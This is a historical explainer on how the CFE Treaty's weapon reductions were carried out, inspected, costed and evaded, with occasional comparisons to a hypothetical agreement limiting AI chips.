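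In 1993, Poland persuaded the Joint Consultative Group to let states use a wrecking ball on more kinds of artillery. The original protocol had allowed this only for self-propelled guns, so the change presumably covered towed ones. That October, the group added the PT-76, a light Soviet vehicle with a tank-like gun, to the list of vehicles that states could convert (Joint Consultative Group, 1993).

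Germany proposed the most thorough new method, a large machine that crushed and cut up whole armoured combat vehicles. The Joint Consultative Group (1993) approved it on 29 June, provided no remaining piece was larger than 500 by 500 by 1,000 millimetres.

The machine created a problem for inspectors, who normally had the right to record a vehicle's factory serial number after its destruction. The parties waived this right for vehicles that went through the machine. In return, inspectors could watch continuously whenever it was in use, and the state using it was not reimbursed for hosting them on those days.

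## How were the reductions scheduled and observed?

Article VIII of the CFE Treaty divided the 40-month reduction period into three phases, because a state with thousands of surplus tanks could otherwise have put off destroying them until the last few months, when the other parties could have done little about a failure. Every state had to complete at least 25 percent of its reduction liability within 16 months, 60 percent within 28 months and all of it within 40 months. The targets applied to each category of weapon separately, so a state that missed its target for tanks could not make up for it with extra artillery.

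States could start slowly, with 16 months to make the first 25 percent of their cuts, but they then had 12 months for the next 35 percent and another 12 for the last 40 percent. Germany, which had 2,834 tanks to cut according to the 1991 figures, had to remove 709 by November 1993, another 992 by November 1994 and the remaining 1,133 in the final year.

The ceilings did not apply until the 40 months had passed. Before then, as *Article VI* explains, a state had to destroy the required share of its surplus but did not have to own fewer weapons overall. An army could take delivery of new tanks while cutting up old ones, provided it was down to its ceiling by the end.

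### Checks before and after

Each state had to announce its liability within 30 days of the treaty taking effect. It calculated this liability from its own declared holdings, so a state that understated its holdings would have had fewer weapons to destroy. The other parties used the first 120 days, known as the baseline period, to check the declarations.

Inspectors visited "objects of verification", the treaty's term for the units (such as regiments) and places (such as depots and military airfields) that held treaty-limited equipment. The negotiators had settled for a sample because they concluded that there were too many to visit in four months, according to *Treaty Periods*, from the American inspection agency's history. Each state had to accept inspections of up to 20 percent of its objects of verification.

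A state could carry out reductions at only two sites during the baseline period, so that the work would not interfere with these checks. Afterwards it could use up to 20 sites at once. Without a limit, a state could have opened more sites than the other side had teams to inspect.

Routine inspections fell to 10 percent a year after the baseline period because inspectors would also be busy at the reduction sites. The rate returned to 20 percent for the 120 days after the final deadline, when inspectors checked whether the remaining weapons were within the ceilings.

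| Stage | Dates | Share of liability due by the end | Routine inspections (share of objects of verification) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline period | July to November 1992 | none | 20% in 120 days |
| Rest of first phase | to November 1993 | 25% | 10% a year |
| Second phase | to November 1994 | 60% | 10% a year |
| Third phase | to November 1995 | 100% | 10% a year |
| Check on remaining holdings | to March 1996 | – | 20% in 120 days |
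| Afterwards | from March 1996 | – | 15% a year |

States had to finish converting tanks to civilian use by the same November 1995 deadline. For armoured combat vehicles, they only had to complete the first step by then, destroying the vehicle's military parts. They had until November 1997 to finish the conversion or destroy the vehicle completely.

### Why the clock started in July 1992

The treaty was supposed to enter into force ten days after the last signatory ratified it. The break-up of the Soviet Union made that date uncertain, because its successor states had to ratify the treaty too. Armenia and Belarus said they would have problems doing so, as Bellamy (1992) reported in *Europe arms treaty comes into force*.

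To get around the delay, all 29 parties agreed at a conference in Helsinki on 10 July 1992 to start applying the treaty on 17 July, whether or not every state had ratified it (*Provisional Application of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 1992). Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan completed their ratifications in October, and the treaty formally took effect on 9 November.

The parties kept 17 July as the official start date for every deadline. If they had counted from November, states would have had until March 1996 to finish their reductions. By the time the last ratifications took effect, inspectors had only a few days of the baseline period left.

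### One batch, from notice to report

Section X of the *Protocol on Inspection* set out how other states could observe reductions. A state had to divide its work at each site into periods of between 30 and 90 days and notify all the other parties at least 15 days before each period began. The notice had to include:

- the site's coordinates and the planned start and finish dates
- the number and types of weapons, and the units they came from
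- the reduction method for each type
- where inspectors should enter the country, and when they had to arrive to see the weapons intact

A state had to give 96 hours' notice to inspect a reduction, compared with 36 hours to inspect a military base. Surprise mattered at a base because the host might hide equipment, but the host of a reduction had already announced what it would destroy and when.

Inspectors could arrive at any point in the period and stay until three days after it ended. They could watch all the work but not delay it. The host did not have to accept more than one team at a time at each site, but several countries could contribute members to the same team.

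Before the work started, inspectors could record the weapons' factory serial numbers or put their own marks on the weapons. The host kept a register at the site listing each weapon's serial number and the dates when workers began and finished reducing it. Afterward, inspectors could check the numbers or marks on the remains against their own list and the register. The host had to keep the remains available for at least three days after the period ended, unless inspectors finished with them sooner.

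In practice, inspectors rarely stayed for the whole period, because it would have cost too much. One team usually came at the start to record the serial numbers, and that team or another came at the end to examine the wreckage.

*U.S. Baseline Reduction Inspections*, also from the agency's history, describes one such batch. On 6 August 1992, a team of five Americans, an Italian, a Belgian, a Canadian and a Briton went to a repair plant at Wünsdorf in Germany, where workers were about to destroy 100 armoured combat vehicles over 30 days. The inspectors recorded all 100 serial numbers and watched workers destroy two of the vehicles, an infantry fighting vehicle and a troop carrier. Their leader signed the report on 8 August. NATO's Verification Coordinating Committee, which scheduled the alliance's inspections, kept the list of serial numbers for the team that would return to confirm that the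 other 98 had been destroyed.

Smaller batches took less time. At a site in Hungary, an American officer recorded the numbers of 14 howitzers in 20 minutes, and the whole inspection took just over 12 hours.

Every inspection ended with a standardised report listing the types and quantities of weapons, any serial numbers the team had recorded and the methods it had observed. The team leader signed the report, and the host's representative had an hour to add written comments and countersign it. Each side kept a copy. Within seven days of the end of the period, the host also had to notify all the parties of what it had reduced.

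Two short visits worked because inspectors could match a wreck to a weapon they had seen intact. Inspectors could check the destruction of AI chips the same way if the remains of each chip still carried a readable serial number or mark. If destruction left only fragments, inspectors would have to watch the chips being destroyed, as CFE inspectors could with Germany's crushing machine.

Some reductions were harder to observe. Inspectors had no right to investigate a weapon that a state reported as lost in an accident. When a state converted a vehicle, inspectors could watch the initial partial destruction, but they could see the final conversion only after it was complete. The state did not have to accept more than ten of these later visits a year.

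### Why states could not refuse these inspections

A state could not refuse an inspection of its reductions, and only visits to completed conversions were limited in number. Each weapon a state reduced no longer counted toward its ceiling, so the other parties had a strong interest in checking every batch. They could inspect the process of reduction as well as its results, according to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*.

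Host states also could not refuse visits to military bases, but the percentage quotas limited the number of visits. In a challenge inspection, a team could ask to search any area of up to 65 square kilometres within the treaty's territory, outside the declared sites, for undeclared weapons. The host had two hours to accept or refuse.

According to *Treaty Periods*, the right to refuse an inspection protected states from inspectors whose real purpose might have nothing to do with the treaty. A team that could search anywhere might choose a weapons laboratory or an intelligence facility. Reduction sites posed much less of this risk because the host chose the location and decided which weapons to bring there.

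A state that refused a challenge inspection had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no treaty-limited equipment. The inspectors could then choose another area, and the refused request did not count toward the quota. Such an assurance was a weaker safeguard than an inspection, but some governments could also check by satellite. The treaty barred states from interfering with satellites or concealing equipment from them.

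### How the inspections went

NATO sent 23 multinational teams to observe reductions during the baseline period. The United States led five of them, two in Ukraine and one each in Germany, Poland and Bulgaria. American inspectors took part in 12 others.

The cost of observing reductions was already a problem. Eastern states initially reduced equipment in small batches over 30 days, so NATO had to send teams often, and many of its members declined to lead them. Colonel Smith, an American commander, recommended smaller teams and larger batches spread over the full 90 days. US policy was to lead every mission NATO offered it and to have at least one American on every team.

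There had been 2,351 inspections of all kinds by November 1995, according to a German government count cited in Wallner's *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (1997). *The CFE Treaty*, the closing chapter of the American agency's history, gives a total of more than 2,500 and reports disputes in fewer than 50. Neither source explains the difference. Both totals include visits to military bases as well as reduction sites, so they do not show how many batches inspectors observed.

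A dispute rate below 2 percent is low, but American teams recorded disagreements much more often. They noted seven "ambiguities", the treaty's term for unresolved questions about compliance, in 51 routine and challenge inspections between November 1992 and November 1995. All seven concerned access to military sites, and *Declared Site and Challenge Inspections Continue* describes them in detail:

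- In Belarus, escorts at Marina Gorka gave the inspectors a site map that left out parts of the base, and then would not let them enter those parts. Similar disputes followed at Baranovichi and Slutsk.
- In Ukraine, escorts at Khmelnitskiy kept inspectors away from three of a brigade's four battalions. Inspectors also met restrictions at Odessa and Stryy.
- In the Czech Republic, officials at Praslavice treated a fence around one regiment as the boundary of the whole site.

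The underlying question was who set a site's boundary. Belarusian officials maintained that the host alone could do so, but the protocol defined a declared site as all the territory within its outer boundary, including associated training and storage areas. Russia had also interpreted the term narrowly during the baseline period. *Declared Site Access* recounts that an American inspector, Jan Karcz, objected that this interpretation did not match the definition in the negotiating record. By the end of that period, Western governments were cautiously optimistic that Russia had changed its approach.

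The Americans' higher rate probably has two causes. The overall total includes reduction inspections, where the boundaries of a base did not matter. American teams also had orders to apply the treaty to the letter, while many other inspectors preferred to follow its spirit. One Bulgarian inspector called the inspections "merely a formality". Some teams may therefore have left small breaches unrecorded.

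The parties disagreed about some reductions, such as those of the 43 disassembled tanks, but the detailed rules left less to argue about. An inspector could measure a cut in a gun tube, while the correct boundary of a base depended on how each side read the treaty.

### Most of the inspectors came from NATO

The two groups had broadly equal rights to inspect each other, but NATO members carried out about two-thirds of the inspections in the German count (1,557 of 2,351). Wallner found that Eastern states had on average received more than twice as many inspections as they had carried out. Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova had not carried out any by November 1995.

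During the baseline period in 1992, American teams completed 44 of the 45 inspections available to them, while Eastern teams completed about two-thirds of the 34 available at American sites. A state had to pay for its inspectors' travel to the host country, which was hard to afford for governments in economic crisis. Russia saved money by inspecting ten American sites in two trips. NATO members could also share the work and exchange results through their committee, whereas former Warsaw Pact members had to organise their own inspections because the Pact had dissolved.

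NATO governments took several steps to reduce the imbalance. In January 1993 they invited guest inspectors from Eastern states to join their teams, and 165 had taken part by the end of the reduction period. This let Eastern governments see reductions in neighbouring countries without paying for a full mission. Inspectors from NATO countries joined 20 inspections that Eastern states carried out in one another's territory. NATO also opened its training courses to Eastern inspectors in 1993.

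In 1994, NATO offered the Eastern states access to VERITY, its database of declared holdings, notifications and inspection reports. All except Moldova used it. A country that could not afford many inspections could read other inspection teams' findings, although it had to rely on records that NATO maintained.

These arrangements, which nobody had foreseen when the treaty was signed in 1990, depended on the end of the Cold War. Two rivals that limited their AI chips might be much less willing to share inspectors or data.

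### What the inspectors could not confirm

Inspectors could confirm that workers had destroyed a particular weapon by an accepted method, but this did not show whether the state had declared all its weapons. A government could have followed every rule at its reduction sites while keeping undeclared tanks elsewhere.

The successor states of the Soviet Union had accepted that their liabilities should add up to the Soviet Union's, but the figures they declared in December 1992 fell short by 1,789 tanks and 819 armoured combat vehicles, according to *Reduction Years*, from the American agency's history. The tank shortfall was nearly a quarter of the 7,575 tanks that the Soviet Union had been due to cut. By November 1994 it had fallen to 539, but the shortfall in armoured combat vehicles had grown to 1,394.

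In Moldova and the Caucasus, armed groups outside government control held some of the missing weapons, and fighting had destroyed others. Departing Russian troops had left behind equipment fit only for scrap, which no state would claim. Armenia and Azerbaijan wanted credit for weapons lost in battle, which the treaty did not allow, and declared no liability. These circumstances, more than deliberate concealment, explain the missing weapons. Observing reductions could not solve the problem, because nobody had scheduled these weapons for reduction. Inspectors also could not safely enter the areas where many of them were.

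Wallner reports that several states lowered their reduction liabilities by declaring weapons to be awaiting export, since those did not count toward the ceilings. Russia listed several hundred weapons as due for removal from the area of application, a category that did not exist in the treaty. Wallner still concludes that on-site inspections confirmed most of the information states provided.

Challenge inspections were meant to find undeclared weapons, but American teams carried out only seven by November 1995, compared with 88 routine inspections. One was at Arkhangelsk in northern Russia in April 1994. The area contained coastal defence and naval aviation forces, which were exempt from routine inspections, so the Americans could enter only because Russia agreed to the challenge. Foreign inspectors had no right to visit sites east of the Urals, so NATO governments had to rely on satellites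 there.

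## What had been destroyed by the deadline, at what cost, and who fell short?

By the end of the reduction period in November 1995, the parties to the CFE Treaty had removed about 50,000 weapons from the count, nearly all they were required to. Most states finished on time. Belarus was far behind because of the cost, Armenia and Azerbaijan had at first declared that they had nothing to cut, and Russia and Ukraine were still arguing over who owned some of the equipment.

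### Why the totals differ

Wallner counted 47,424 weapon reductions by the deadline, or 95 percent of what was due. *The CFE Treaty*, part of the American inspection agency's history, puts the total at 50,170, more than the treaty required. *Residual Levels*, another part of that history, gives 64,854, which is the net fall in the weapons that states declared they held.

| Category | Reductions (Wallner) | Reductions (US inspection agency) | Net fall in holdings, July 1992 to November 1995 |
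|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 18,295 | 19,200 | 22,174 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 17,435 | 18,600 | 26,203 |
| Artillery | 9,349 | 9,800 | 12,495 |
| Combat aircraft | 2,096 | 2,200 | 3,494 |
| Attack helicopters | 249 | 370 | 488 |
| Total | 47,424 | 50,170 | 64,854 |

(The tank figure in the last column is the sum of the country figures. The agency's printed subtotal for the Eastern states is ten too low.)

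Neither source explains why the first two totals differ by 2,746, but Wallner's may leave out cuts beyond what the treaty required. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 1997) compared each state's required reductions with those it had made by January 1997. The extra cuts came to nearly 2,900 weapons, including 632 by Poland, 626 by Greece, 597 by Hungary and 452 by the United States.

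Wallner's 95 percent is probably a share of a total that includes liabilities no state had accepted. SIPRI counts only accepted liabilities, which come to 48,108, and Wallner's 47,424 would be almost 99 percent of that. In November 1994 the Soviet Union's successors still had not claimed another 539 tanks and 1,394 armoured combat vehicles. Adding these brings the amount due to about 50,000, and 47,424 is 95 percent of it. Wallner does not set out the calculation.

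On 17 November 1995, President Clinton announced that the parties had "destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of military equipment" (Clinton (1995), in *Statement on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty*). "Destroyed" was too strong, because the American agency's total also includes weapons that states converted, decommissioned, reclassified or put on display. Nobody seems to have published the share that they cut up.

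Six months later, the parties put the total at more than 58,000 in the *Final Document* of their first review conference (1996). According to SIPRI, just over 50,000 of these were inside the area of application. Most of the others were Soviet weapons east of the Urals, which Moscow had promised to destroy in a separate pledge. Giveh and Kimball give a total of more than 72,000 without a breakdown. This figure presumably includes cuts from later years.

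The net fall in holdings is the number of weapons that left a state's declared forces for any reason, minus the number that arrived. American holdings in Europe fell by 8,128 weapons, although the United States reduced only 644 under the treaty. It brought most of the others home with its forces or gave them to allies.

### Who missed the deadline?

The parties as a whole were ahead of schedule for most of the reduction period. By November 1994 they had completed more than 70 percent of their reductions, when the treaty required 60 percent. A British government table in Hansard's *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty* lists what each state still had to destroy at that point. The entries add up to about 13,600 weapons, including 2,291 for Russia, 2,069 for Romania and 1,465 for Germany. Germany finished in May 1995, and Romania also met the deadline.

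*The CFE Treaty* lists six states that did not: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Belarus, Ukraine and Russia.

**Belarus** had inherited a large Soviet arsenal and expected that destroying the surplus would cost $33 million. In February 1995 it stopped work, citing economic difficulties. The government said it would rather sell its surplus tanks than pay to destroy them, and that it expected Western help. NATO countries protested formally, which had no effect. Belarus started again in October, after the German foreign minister had promised support and the first technical assistance had arrived.

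Belarus did not finish on time. At the deadline, its foreign minister said the country had met 70 percent of its obligations and needed more Western money for the rest, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Belarus Claims to Achieve 70 Percent of Arms Reduction Targets*. The defence ministry reported eliminating 1,303 tanks, 1,001 armoured vehicles and 84 combat aircraft.

The Joint Consultative Group gave Belarus until 26 April 1996. Belarus missed that date too, with about 130 tanks and 104 armoured combat vehicles left to reduce, and then broke a promise to finish by the review conference in May. It transferred some of its surplus to Bulgaria and Hungary. SIPRI's table shows Belarus's reductions as complete on 1 January 1997, more than 13 months after the original deadline.

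**Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia** posed a different problem, because war had left their governments without full control of their territory or equipment. Azerbaijan said it could not account for about 700 weapons lost to rebel forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. Its declared holdings had grown by 1,142 weapons since July 1992, and in November 1995 it had 835 armoured combat vehicles against a ceiling of 220. By January 1997 it had reduced 126 weapons of all kinds and still had 551 armoured combat vehicles. Armenia eventually accepted a liability to reduce 65 armoured combat vehicles and had reduced 18. Georgia did not declare its holdings at the deadline.

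**Russia and Ukraine** had met their main liabilities, but they disagreed about how to divide the Black Sea Fleet. The fleet's marines and coastal defence units had tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery, some of which the Soviet Union had promised in 1991 to reduce. Ukraine would not start reducing the 1,228 items that SIPRI lists as its share until the two governments settled the dispute.

Some statements about Russia's compliance contradict each other because Russia had made the cuts required inside the area of application, leaving aside the fleet, but was well behind on the weapons east of the Urals. Lunev's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* reports that the defence minister, Pavel Grachev, announced shortly before the deadline that Russia could not comply on time. The same month, the Russian General Staff declared that Russia had met its liabilities.

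Russia also had too many weapons in the flank zone, a part of the area of application that included the Caucasus and had its own limits. Russia was fighting in Chechnya and did not want to withdraw the weapons. In May 1996, the parties agreed to shrink the zone and gave Russia until the end of May 1999 to meet new limits for the original area. Until then, it could keep roughly what it already had there. The compromise kept Russia in the treaty, but Russia had gained higher limits by breaking the old ones. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which were not parties, objected that the compromise allowed Russia more armoured vehicles near their borders.

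### The tanks nobody owned

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the reduction liabilities that the Soviet Union's successors had accepted in December 1992 fell short of the Soviet Union's by 1,789 tanks and 819 armoured combat vehicles, but exceeded it by 401 combat aircraft, 115 attack helicopters and 68 pieces of artillery. This mixture suggests that the new governments were unsure what they had inherited.

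The Soviet Union's successor states never accepted its full reduction liability. In SIPRI's figures for January 1997, the tank liabilities of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus add up to about 640 fewer than the Soviet Union's 7,575, and no other successor had accepted any tank liability. SIPRI's finding that the parties achieved 105.9 percent of their liabilities is too favourable, because it includes extra cuts in countries like Poland and Greece but leaves out the weapons that no state had agreed to reduce.

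At the 1996 review conference, the parties expressed concern about equipment "unaccounted for and uncontrolled within the Treaty". They raised the same problem at the next conference, in 2001, according to Dunay's *The CFE Process after the Second Review Conference of the Treaty*.

An agreement on AI chips could run into this problem without any state breaking up. A chip company might go bankrupt, or a cloud provider might own chips in one country and rent them to customers in another. The agreement would need to specify which government had to account for those chips.

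### Meeting a liability without destroying anything

Diplomats used "cascading" to mean transferring surplus weapons to another member of the same group. The recipient took on any reductions the transfer made necessary, so if it was already at its ceiling, it had to remove one old tank for every tank it received. The two alliances could therefore keep their newest weapons and destroy their oldest.

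NATO members used cascading extensively. *Cost of Disarmament*, Renner's 1996 study for the Bonn International Center for Conversion, reports that the United States avoided any binding obligation to destroy equipment during the first full year of reductions by giving weapons to its allies. The United States still chose to destroy more than 600 old tanks it had stored in Italy.

The effect is visible when SIPRI's reduction totals are set beside the changes in holdings from *Residual Levels*:

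| State | Weapons reduced under the treaty by January 1997 | Change in holdings, July 1992 to November 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 10,395 | −17,336 |
| Germany | 8,586 | −13,701 |
| Romania | 5,065 | −5,295 |
| Greece | 2,144 | +599 |
| Turkey | 1,302 | +45 |
| United States | 644 | −8,128 |

Greece removed more than 2,000 weapons but ended up with 599 more than it had at the start. Turkey's holdings also grew slightly. Both countries had ceilings higher than their holdings in some categories, so they could accept or buy weapons in those categories while destroying weapons in others.

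Germany was on the giving side of the same process. It had to dispose of the East German army's equipment, which left it with more to remove than any other country except Russia. Its holdings fell by 5,115 more weapons than it reduced under the treaty, so at least that many left by other routes. Wallner reports that Germany met a substantial part of its liability by selling or giving weapons to NATO allies. Renner puts Germany's income from exporting East German military equipment between 1990 and 1993 at roughly DM 1.1 billion, although this presumably included equipment that the treaty did not limit.

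Cascading was harder for the Eastern states after the Warsaw Pact dissolved, but it picked up in 1995 as the deadline approached. Russia gave Bulgaria 100 T-72 tanks and 100 infantry fighting vehicles. Hungary bought 100 T-72s from Belarus at a reduced price to replace its older T-55s. The sale saved Belarus the cost of destroying the tanks and let Hungary improve its army within the same ceiling.

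A limit on AI chips could prevent this kind of upgrade by counting computing power instead of chips. An ally at its ceiling that received one new chip would then have to give up several old ones.

States could also export weapons out of the treaty's area. Hungary, Poland, Romania and Slovakia faced complaints that they had marked some equipment for export instead of destroying it. Wallner calls disarming Europe by arming other regions "at best a morally questionable undertaking", even if the treaty allowed it. Wallner also blames the high cost of approved destruction methods for making exports attractive. There was plenty of demand for second-hand weapons, which Renner estimates made up 30 to 40 percent of all major arms exports in 1994.

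### What it cost

Renner estimates that the whole process cost no more than $1 billion to $2 billion. Spread over about 50,000 weapons, that is $20,000 to $40,000 each.

The estimate is rough because many governments kept poor records. Many also left out the pay of soldiers who did the work, since the soldiers would have been paid anyway. The figures do not subtract income from scrap metal and parts, so net costs could be higher or lower than the estimate.

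Germany's costs are the best documented, but the sources still disagree widely. Renner calculates from government budget documents that Germany spent DM 864 million (slightly more than $500 million) on destruction from 1991 to 1994, nearly half of it in 1994. Verification cost only DM 7 million over those four years. Wallner, however, puts the cost of the whole German process at "more than 100 million DM".

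Wallner's figure is a minimum, so it does not strictly contradict Renner's, but Renner's is more than eight times as high, and the gap needs some explanation. Renner's total may include work unrelated to the treaty. Germany was also disposing of nearly 300,000 tons of East German ammunition, and Renner notes that governments usually included ammunition in a general budget for weapons disposal. Wallner's figure may cover only the approved procedures at reduction sites.

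Dividing each estimate by the number of weapons gives a wide range:

| Estimate | Total cost | Weapons | Cost per weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties (Renner) | $1–2 billion | about 50,000 | $20,000–40,000 |
| Germany (Renner) | about $500 million | 8,586 | about $58,000 |
| Germany (Wallner, at Renner's exchange rate) | about $58 million | 8,586 | about $7,000 |
| Belarus (its own estimate, in Renner) | $33 million | 3,247 | about $10,000 |

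Belarus's estimate is close to the lower German figure. Wages were much lower in Belarus, but it had less suitable equipment. If Renner's German figure includes other work, the cost of cutting up a tank was probably closer to $10,000 than $60,000.

Some countries made money. Spain spent 610 million pesetas from 1992 to 1994 and recovered about 2 billion by reusing the materials. The Czech Republic had spent $2 million by early 1994 and apparently recovered all of it. Most other NATO members spent less than $5 million a year. The United States spent $134 million from 1991 to 1994, but that figure included inspections, diplomacy and administration.

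These sums were small for Western governments and large for Eastern ones, which had most of the weapons and the least money. Russia complained repeatedly and would have preferred to leave its surplus tanks to rust. In 1994, several Eastern states asked the Joint Consultative Group for an international fund to pay for destruction, but did not get one. Belarus stopped destroying weapons in 1995, and the other parties had to negotiate help for it separately. A fund might have prevented the delay, although it might also have encouraged governments that could afford the work to wait for someone else to pay.

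NATO's Verification Coordinating Committee concluded in late 1994 that destroying or decommissioning surplus equipment cost less than mothballing it, since an army has to guard and maintain stored weapons.

The main cost of eliminating AI chips would be the loss of the chips, not the work of destroying them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each, which is about as much as Renner's overall estimate for getting rid of a weapon. Most surplus tanks had little value except as scrap or exports, so CFE governments mainly argued about who would pay for the labour. Owners of AI chips would want compensation for equipment that still earned money.

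### How much did the treaty cause?

States might have eliminated many of these weapons even without the treaty. The Cold War had ended, the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and defence budgets were falling. An encyclopedia entry, *CFE Treaty*, concludes that the treaty codified a situation that "probably would have emerged in any case". Dunay argues that the threat the treaty addressed was already out of date when the parties signed it. In a 1996 motion in the German parliament, *Entschließungsantrag der Gruppe der PDS*, the left-wing PDS dismissed the cuts of the early 1990s as mostly the removal of overcapacity that no longer had any military purpose.

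Tight budgets explain a good deal of the reductions. Lachowski, in *Conventional arms control and security cooperation in Europe*, describes the changes in Europe's armed forces as "mostly driven by budgetary squeezes". *Residual Levels* also gives economic reasons for cuts beyond the required level in Russia, Poland and Ukraine.

Remaining holdings support this view, especially for NATO. Each group could have kept 78,800 weapons across the five categories. In November 1995, NATO members had 57,194, more than a quarter below the limit, so the ceilings cannot explain how far they cut. The limits may have mattered more to the Eastern states, which had 73,619, only 7 percent below.

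But a government can also store a tank it no longer needs, sell it or leave it in a field, all of which are usually cheaper in the short run than destroying it. Several pieces of evidence suggest that the treaty made states destroy weapons they would otherwise have stored, sold or abandoned.

SIPRI's figures show that eight states, including Germany, Romania and Britain, reduced exactly as many weapons as the treaty required. Russia, which had to remove more than 10,000, exceeded its requirement by 33. If states had been scrapping obsolete equipment for their own reasons, their reductions would hardly have matched the requirements so closely. Some of these states removed other weapons as well, but they seem to have used the treaty's procedures only for the reductions it required.

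Belarus and Russia are further evidence. Belarus said openly that it would rather sell its tanks, and resumed destroying them after other governments applied pressure and offered help. By the deadline, Russia had met its legally binding liability west of the Urals, where inspectors could watch, but only about a third of its political pledge east of the Urals, where they could not.

The treaty therefore probably had more influence on how states disposed of their surplus, and how quickly, than on the size of the armies they kept. Conditions were also unusually favourable, since few of the governments involved wanted the weapons back. AI chips are in high demand, and a treaty to reduce their number would have to overcome that demand with little help from falling budgets.

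### The end of the treaty

The treaty's ceilings still divided Europe into two groups of states after one group, the Warsaw Pact, had dissolved. As former Pact members prepared to join NATO, the parties negotiated an adapted treaty with limits for individual countries and territories, and signed it in Istanbul in 1999. Russia also promised to withdraw its forces from Georgia and Moldova. NATO members refused to ratify the adapted treaty while Russian forces remained there. Russia objected to the delay, to the flank limits, and to the Baltic states and Slovenia being outside the treaty.

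On 14 July 2007, Russia announced that it would suspend the original treaty after 150 days. It stopped sharing information and no longer accepted the ceilings. It kept its seat in the Joint Consultative Group until 2015, when it announced that it would stop attending, according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023).

Russia's formal withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023, in the second year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Moscow blamed NATO's support for Ukraine and the alliance's decision to admit Finland and Sweden. NATO announced the same day that its members in the treaty would suspend it for as long as necessary. The American suspension began on 7 December and applied to every other party. The United States cited a fundamental change in the circumstances under which the parties had agreed to be bound as the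 legal basis (Sullivan 2023, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension of the CFE Treaty*).

The allies suspended the treaty instead of withdrawing, which left them able to resume it. Several said they would voluntarily keep to some of its provisions. The US State Department argued that the suspension would strengthen NATO by removing restrictions on its planning, deployments and exercises.

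## What happened to weapons moved out of reach before signature, and could chips be moved too?

The CFE Treaty covered only weapons west of the Ural Mountains, and the Soviet Union moved some 57,000 weapons east of them before it signed. The treaty did not yet exist, so no rule forbade this. NATO governments then spent more than twelve years getting about a quarter of that number destroyed. Owners of AI chips could also respond to treaty talks by moving their chips out of reach, and chips are much easier to move than tanks.

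### Tanks sent east

In July 1988, the Soviet Union had 41,580 tanks in what became the area of application. By 18 November 1990, the day before the signing, it had 20,694. Soviet diplomats explained that the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks, and most of the others had gone east. The Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) gives the numbers moved since January 1989 and what became of them:

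| Category | Moved east | Given to units there | Put in storage | Kept for replacement and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 16,400 | 8,000 | 8,400 | – |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 15,900 | 11,200 | 4,700 | – |
| Artillery | 25,000 | 1,600 | 16,400 | 7,000 |
| Total | 57,300 | 20,800 | 29,500 | 7,000 |

If the 16,400 tanks had stayed where they were and the ceiling had been the same, the Soviet Union would have had to cut about 24,000 tanks instead of 7,575.

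The move also reduced the number of inspections. Many units no longer had any treaty-limited equipment, so the number of Soviet sites open to routine inspection fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000. Inspectors could visit a fifth of these during the baseline period, which meant fewer than 200 visits instead of about 300.

Moscow had reasons unrelated to the treaty for moving the weapons. It was shrinking its army and withdrawing from Eastern Europe, so it needed somewhere to put the equipment. Its foreign minister had also told the United States about the move in a letter five weeks before the signing. Still, no other signatory had done anything similar, and according to *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, from the American inspection agency's history, some observers suspected an attempt to get around the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks*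 describes the transfer as legal but, in NATO's view, contrary to the spirit of the talks.

The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control*, written the week before the signing, warned that the Soviet army could rush the weapons back into Europe in a crisis if it maintained them well. It also complained that US Secretary of State James Baker had received only vague assurances that most of them would be destroyed or converted.

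### Tanks given to the navy

The Soviet Union had also reassigned weapons inside the area of application. The army transferred three motor rifle divisions to the naval infantry and gave 813 tanks to a new coastal defence force. The Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the country's land-based nuclear missiles, had 1,701 armoured personnel carriers. Soviet officials argued that none of this equipment counted, because the treaty did not cover the organisations that held it.

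The Soviet Union corrected its declaration in February 1991 but still left out almost 5,500 weapons in these forces and in civil defence units, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an American legal commentary. All 21 other signatories rejected the Soviet interpretation. Baker announced that President Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate, and ratification stalled.

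The reassigned weapons were less than a tenth as numerous as those sent east, but they caused the more serious dispute. The weapons sent beyond the Urals had left the treaty's territory before it was signed, while the naval tanks were still in Europe. If a state could exempt a tank by giving it to a different service, the ceilings would do very little to limit how many tanks it kept there.

### One binding pledge and one political one

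The Soviet Union settled both disputes on 14 June 1991 with two statements. The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), which was legally binding, dealt with the reassigned weapons. The navy could keep its weapons, but the Soviet Union had to make room for them under its ceiling by removing the same number elsewhere: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery.

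Half of the tanks and artillery had to go within the area of application, under the treaty's own procedures. The Soviet Union could move the other half east of the Urals and destroy an equal number there. (Half of 933 is 466.5. The Soviet negotiators called destroying half a tank "absurd" and agreed to 467.)

The rocket forces kept their 1,701 personnel carriers outside the ceiling, on the grounds that these vehicles were for internal security. But the rocket forces could not exceed that number or have any other kind of treaty-limited equipment.

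The statement also provided that, from then on, all weapons of the limited types on land within the area would count "irrespective of assignment" unless a document specifically exempted them. The American commentary calls this in many ways the statement's most important provision.

The other statement, which was only a political commitment, covered the weapons already beyond the Urals. The Soviet government promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 pieces of artillery by the end of 1995. These 14,500 weapons were equal to about a quarter of those it had moved. It could choose any weapons east of the Urals to destroy or convert, including old ones that had always been there, and replace them with newer ones from Europe.

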